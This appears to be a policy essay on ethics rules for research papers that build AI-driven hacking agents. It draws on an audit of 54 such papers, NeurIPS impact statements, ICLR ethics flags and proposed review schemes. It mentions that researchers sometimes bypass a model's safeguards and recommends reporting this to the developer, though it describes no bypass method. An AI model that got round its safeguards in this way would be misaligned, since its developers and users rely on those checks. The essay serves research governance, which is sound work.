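Happe and Cito count three things as concrete mitigations: reporting a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. They do not count experiment safeguards. Only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete mitigation, although 31 (57%) recognised dual use.

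Of the 31 papers whose authors recognised dual use, 52% included at least generic advice on addressing it, compared with 9% of the others. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Concrete mitigations appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

Based on these numbers, a rule requiring papers to mention misuse might have only a limited effect on mitigation. If such a rule had made the other 23 papers recognise dual use too, and they had reported concrete mitigations as often as the first 31 did, about 12 of the 54 papers would have reported one, or 23% instead of 15%. Even that estimate is probably too high, because authors who raise misuse unprompted are likely to care more about it than authors who are required to.

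### Limits of the audit

Four of the eight papers with a concrete mitigation qualified only because their authors had restricted access. Without those four papers, the share falls to 7%. Restricting access keeps a tool from some attackers, so it is reasonable to count it. But a paper that withholds its code and offers defenders nothing then gets the same credit as one that explains how to detect an AI attacker.

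Omissions are also hard to interpret. In the 43% of papers that did not mention code availability, authors may have held their code back for safety, planned to publish it later, or never considered the question. Some authors may have warned a vendor without writing about it. Happe and Cito accept this and describe an omission as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct.

They also calculated a best case, treating every silent paper as having withheld its code for safety, counting generic advice, and assuming that anyone who protected the laboratory had also recognised the danger. On those assumptions, 52 papers count as recognising the danger and 38 as acting on it, which lowers the ratio from about 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. The lower ratio depends on dozens of authors having protected the public without mentioning it.

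Happe and Cito were also judging some of their own work. Happe is an author of five of the 54 papers, and one of those five, *Cochise*, is among the four papers credited with specific advice for defenders. Scoring by language models offers some protection against bias, and Happe and Cito published every paper's score so that others can check the scoring.

Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 (70%) recognised dual use, compared with 12 (44%) of the other 27. Perhaps authors who release an attack tool feel obliged to justify it. But a difference this large between two groups of 27 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the second group is a mixture. Only 4 of its papers withheld or restricted something for security, and 3 of those recognised dual use. The other 23 did not mention availability, and 9 of them (39%) recognised dual use. The comparison is therefore mostly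 between authors who discussed their release and authors who wrote little about release or dual use. It is evidence against assuming that people who publish attack code haven't noticed the danger, but it cannot show that releasing or withholding code affects how careful authors are.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit cannot measure the rules' effect, but it provides a baseline for comparison with later papers. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist. Testing an agent in an isolated laboratory requires no ethics board approval, and an agent that uses known weaknesses has no new flaw to disclose, so authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing stakeholders and harms.

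The rules of leading conferences would also have applied to few of these papers. Of the 35 that Happe and Cito found through Scopus, only two appeared at any of the six conferences: PentestGPT at USENIX Security in 2024, and Perses, an agent for gaining administrator rights, at AsiaCCS in 2025. The others appeared in journals or at other conferences. Some of the 19 preprints may since have appeared at one of the six.

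### Security papers more widely

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, the last year in which none of the four required every paper to discuss ethics. It found that 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Of the 315 that did, 270 had a separate section for it.

Of the 116 studies that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 papers (21%). Reviewers and university boards have long expected such a discussion in studies of people, so the difference is consistent with the idea that expectations change what authors write. But studies of people also raise more obvious ethical questions, and many of the papers that left ethics out were proofs or system designs with little to discuss.

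When technical papers did discuss ethics, they mostly described telling vendors about vulnerabilities. Across all the papers, 257 mentioned such disclosure, while 159 discussed balancing or reducing risks. Sri Ramulu and colleagues give no separate figure for misuse, so their results cannot show whether researchers who build attack agents recognise misuse more or less often than other security researchers.

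They also interviewed 24 researchers, several of whom had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do it ethically on a university network. Published papers contain no trace of abandoned projects and little of the deliberation that the interviewees described. Part of the gap in Happe and Cito's audit may therefore reflect deliberation that researchers did but left out of their papers. However, people who agree to an interview about ethics are likely to take the subject seriously, and may describe their own conduct favourably. Some mitigations, such as advice to defenders, also have to be published to work.

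### The year NeurIPS required a statement

The best-documented case of compulsion is NeurIPS 2020, which required every accepted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 of them. Authors opted out in about 10% of the papers, for instance by stating that the requirement was not applicable, which the organisers allowed for theoretical work. Even in the theory category, 75% of authors wrote something. Such statements had been rare before, so the rule clearly changed what authors wrote.

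Most statements were short. They averaged 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year. The great majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half spent less than one. About 16% asked someone else for help.

One exception was OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, which had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed potential misuse in detail, and the paper credited the people who had analysed threats. NeurIPS had set no length limit on statements, so authors who wanted to do this work had a place to publish it.

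Misuse was a minor theme. Ashurst and colleagues counted the word "malicious" 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used it, though authors can describe misuse in other words. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) covers a random sample of 300 statements. Some authors described misuse by malicious actors, such as the creation of fake news. Others described benefits at length and added a brief caveat near the end. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, wrote that any such method, including theirs, might have military uses. Another made a marginal-risk argument, that its method was unlikely to facilitate misuse because it only improved on existing capabilities.

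Authors suggested solutions less often than they described effects. In the sample, 21% recommended ways to make AI safer or more effective to use, and 24% said who should act to reduce harm, including themselves, other researchers, practitioners, companies and policymakers. Many of these recommendations were for future work, whereas Happe and Cito looked for steps that authors had already taken. So even where a statement was compulsory, there was a similar gap between naming a problem and dealing with it.

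The NeurIPS rule was not a fair test of what compulsory requirements can do for dual-use research. Most NeurIPS papers present no attack, and a short statement may be all they need. NeurIPS also announced the rule when many projects were nearly finished, gave little guidance, and told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process encouraged minimal effort, but that one year was too short to judge the idea's full potential.

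### Whether authors change the research itself

Researchers can improve an ethics statement without making the project safer. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the research itself. They used ICLR because it publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Between 2022 and 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review, and 1,857 of those were unsuccessful or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later versions, checked each candidate by hand and identified 446 resubmissions.

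| What changed in relation to the ethical concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% |

Of the 76 papers with substantial changes, 71 changed their procedures (such as consent, oversight, access or release) and 5 changed only their methods (such as data, models or experiments). This is mildly encouraging for dual-use work, where the most important decision is often about release, but the study has no separate count of release decisions.

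Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of those concessions were missing from the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might well not raise it.

The 17% figure could understate the influence of flags, because the researchers could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and some flags may have been mistaken. It could also overstate that influence, because authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The flags covered every kind of ethical concern, including discrimination and privacy, so the figure may be different for attack papers. A general requirement to reflect on harm would probably influence research less than these flags did, because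 the reviewers had named a specific problem and the authors had read it.

Reviewing projects earlier has produced more promising results. Researchers applying to one large AI funding programme at Stanford had to describe their project's risks to society and complete a review before they received the money. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, which covered 41 proposals. Reviewers came from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science. Dual use was among the problems they raised most often.

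Of the researchers who answered the team's survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel asked for further discussion on every large grant but only 29% of the small ones, so some researchers may have changed their plans while writing the statement, before the panel replied. They may also have answered too favorably. The survey measured opinions at one university, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that skipped the review.

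### The case for compulsion

Researchers who publish an attack agent receive the citations, while strangers suffer most of the harm if someone misuses it. Authors therefore have less reason to look for harms than for benefits. Happe and Cito's results fit this explanation, since every paper named someone who would benefit but only 31% listed adversaries among the people it might affect. A voluntary rule lets authors with this incentive decide whether to follow it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that authors in that field seldom wrote statements, and that many of those who did failed to engage with the ethical implications of their work.

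Compulsory requirements also give reviewers something to check. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues pointed out that reviewers cannot determine whether a study was ethical, only whether its authors addressed the ethical issues in writing. Reviewers can, for example, test a written claim that existing tools are just as effective. If the authors never mention misuse, reviewers have to notice the danger, work out who might exploit it and ask about it, usually in a field where the other submissions also present attacks.

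The third argument is that thinking about risks early changes projects. Bernstein and colleagues' survey supports this, as do the interviews about abandoned ideas. A rule that applies at submission can have this effect only if authors know about it when they plan the work. The NeurIPS rule came too late to influence planning in 2020, but a stable rule would give authors more notice with each new project. Conferences that change their requirements every year lose much of this benefit.

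### Objections and replies

Many researchers reply that they cannot foresee what others will do with their work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, agree that this is notoriously difficult, especially for foundational research. Others have questioned whether computer scientists have the training to do it, or would just write what one critic called "speculative fiction". The objection is strong for a new optimisation method, which could be used for almost anything. It is much weaker for an agent built to break into computers, because misusing it means doing the same thing without the owner's permission. Later models may make the agent more capable, but its authors can at least say which result would change their assessment.

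There is better evidence for a second objection, that statements become paperwork. Authors in the NeurIPS survey spent little time on theirs, and some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that too much regulation would lead authors to have language models write the section. The statements also take considerable time in total. At one hour each, statements for the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would have taken about 12 years of full-time work.

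An hour spent on a statement is little compared with the months that go into a paper, and most papers need only a short one. The better reply is that authors write empty statements partly because the question is so general. They can answer "Discuss the potential negative impact of your work" with a sentence about malicious actors. They would have to be more specific if asked what their code adds to the best existing tool, provided that reviewers read the answer and can act on it.

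Compulsory requirements might also discourage useful attack research, which teaches defenders which attacks to expect. A nervous reviewer may reject a paper that describes a danger candidly but accept one that plays it down. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Prunkl and colleagues expected incentives to push researchers towards discussing minor risks, or risks that did not threaten their own interests. Some security researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they had seen reviewers apply inflexible standards or misjudge a study from another country.

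Asking authors to explain an attack does not forbid them from publishing it, and conferences can tell reviewers in advance not to reject a paper simply because it is honest about remaining harm. NeurIPS already asks reviewers to reward candour. In one of the ICLR cases, the reviewer who raised the ethical concern scored the paper higher than the other reviewers. One case proves little, and nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. A conference could at least publish how many attack papers it rejected on ethical grounds and why, so that authors would not have to guess.

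Another complaint is that peer review comes too late, which Nishi and colleagues give as a reason so few resubmissions changed. This complaint is weaker for an attack agent tested on isolated machines, because reviewers can still influence its release unless the code is already public.

One objection is that preprints escape the rules. Preprints in the audit discussed ethics at least as often as indexed papers, but that doesn't protect against careless authors. Conferences could follow the ACL and apply some rules to what authors post before submission. Funders and universities control money and employment, so they can reach researchers earlier, but they have little influence over independent programmers. No conference rule can fully answer this objection, and compulsion will work best on researchers who need the approval of the institution imposing it.

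### Comparing the remedies

Several groups have proposed replacing or supplementing the general ethics statement. Their proposals address different weaknesses.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific mitigations and residual harm | Claims that reviewers can check | Authors can offer generic advice |
| Require a structured dual-use assessment | A comparison with what attackers can already do | Few reviewers know enough about attackers to judge it |
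| Review projects before they start | Advice while the design can still change | Nobody knows yet how capable the result will be |
| Reserve effort for high-risk papers | More time for serious cases | Someone has to recognise those cases |
| Carry ethics flags over to the next submission | Follow-up after a rejection | Authors would have to report their own flags |

Happe and Cito would ask authors what concrete steps prevent harm and what residual harm they accept, instead of asking who could be harmed. Their checklist for attack papers also includes recommendations to defenders and, if the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, a report to its developer. They would involve an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, even if the target's owner has agreed, because a mistake could affect someone else's machine. Four papers in the audit had tested agents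 on dedicated systems over the public internet without reporting any ethics review.

A compulsory question about mitigations is the most direct response to the gap the audit found, and it would take little effort to add. Its weakness is that authors can give generic answers. In the audit, 13 of the 17 papers with advice for defenders gave only generic advice, so reviewers would have to reject answers such as "keep software up to date". For an invented attack agent, a better answer might be that a published detection rule caught the agent in 18 of 20 test runs, that organisations without network monitoring remain exposed, and that the authors accept this because an existing open tool captures nearly as many of the same machines. A reviewer can question every part of that answer. Some attacks have no good mitigation, and the question should allow authors to say so, or they will invent one.

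Authors who must answer a specific question can still choose which harms to discuss. The six-step assessment by Kapoor and colleagues gives them less choice because it requires a baseline and evidence of marginal risk. The review boards that Happe and colleagues propose would go further, but they would need members who know how attackers operate, which most university ethics boards lack. Requiring this much effort for every attack paper would be excessive, but it makes more sense when an agent performs far better than existing tools or can damage physical infrastructure.

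**Early review.** Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper. Many of the researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed wanted a shared body that could advise on a study while it was still being designed, but nobody knew who would staff or fund it. Stanford avoided part of that problem by attaching its review to grants that a university institute was already assessing. As a smaller step, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests collecting the statement when authors register their abstract, a week before the deadline, and showing them good examples. That would give authors enough time to improve a statement or reconsider a release, but not to redesign a study.

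Early review suits experiments with risky methods better than attack agents, because an agent's danger depends on how well it works. A panel that approved Incalmo as a proposal would not have known how often it would succeed. The first review of an attack agent should therefore require a second review at a set point, such as the first successful attack on a complete network, and before the authors post any code.

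USENIX made its ethics appendix optional for 2027 to concentrate effort on high-risk papers. This spares researchers with harmless papers the work, but those with the most dangerous papers may not recognise the danger, as one chair told Hantke and colleagues. A conference could still spare authors most of the work by asking each of them two or three factual questions, such as whether the paper presents a new attack, whether it releases anything that can carry one out, and whether the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards. Authors can answer such questions in a minute without having thought about ethics. Anyone who answered yes would then have to give specific mitigations.

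Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about an earlier ethics flag, and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would assess this, and the ordinary reviewers would not learn of the earlier rejection. This would stop authors from waiting for a less attentive reviewer. But authors would also have to answer a mistaken flag again at every conference, and reviewers who knew this might hesitate to flag a paper.

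The proposals are compatible, and the least burdensome combination is probably a few factual questions for everyone, followed by specific ones for attack papers. It is still unclear whether this would change behaviour. Conferences could test it by randomly giving half of the attack-paper authors the general question and the other half the specific one, then comparing what they release and what they offer defenders. If the specific question doubled the share of concrete mitigations from 23% to 46%, conferences would need about 66 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 132 papers, more than twice as many as Happe and Cito found in over three years, so several conferences would have to run the experiment together and keep their rules unchanged until it ended.
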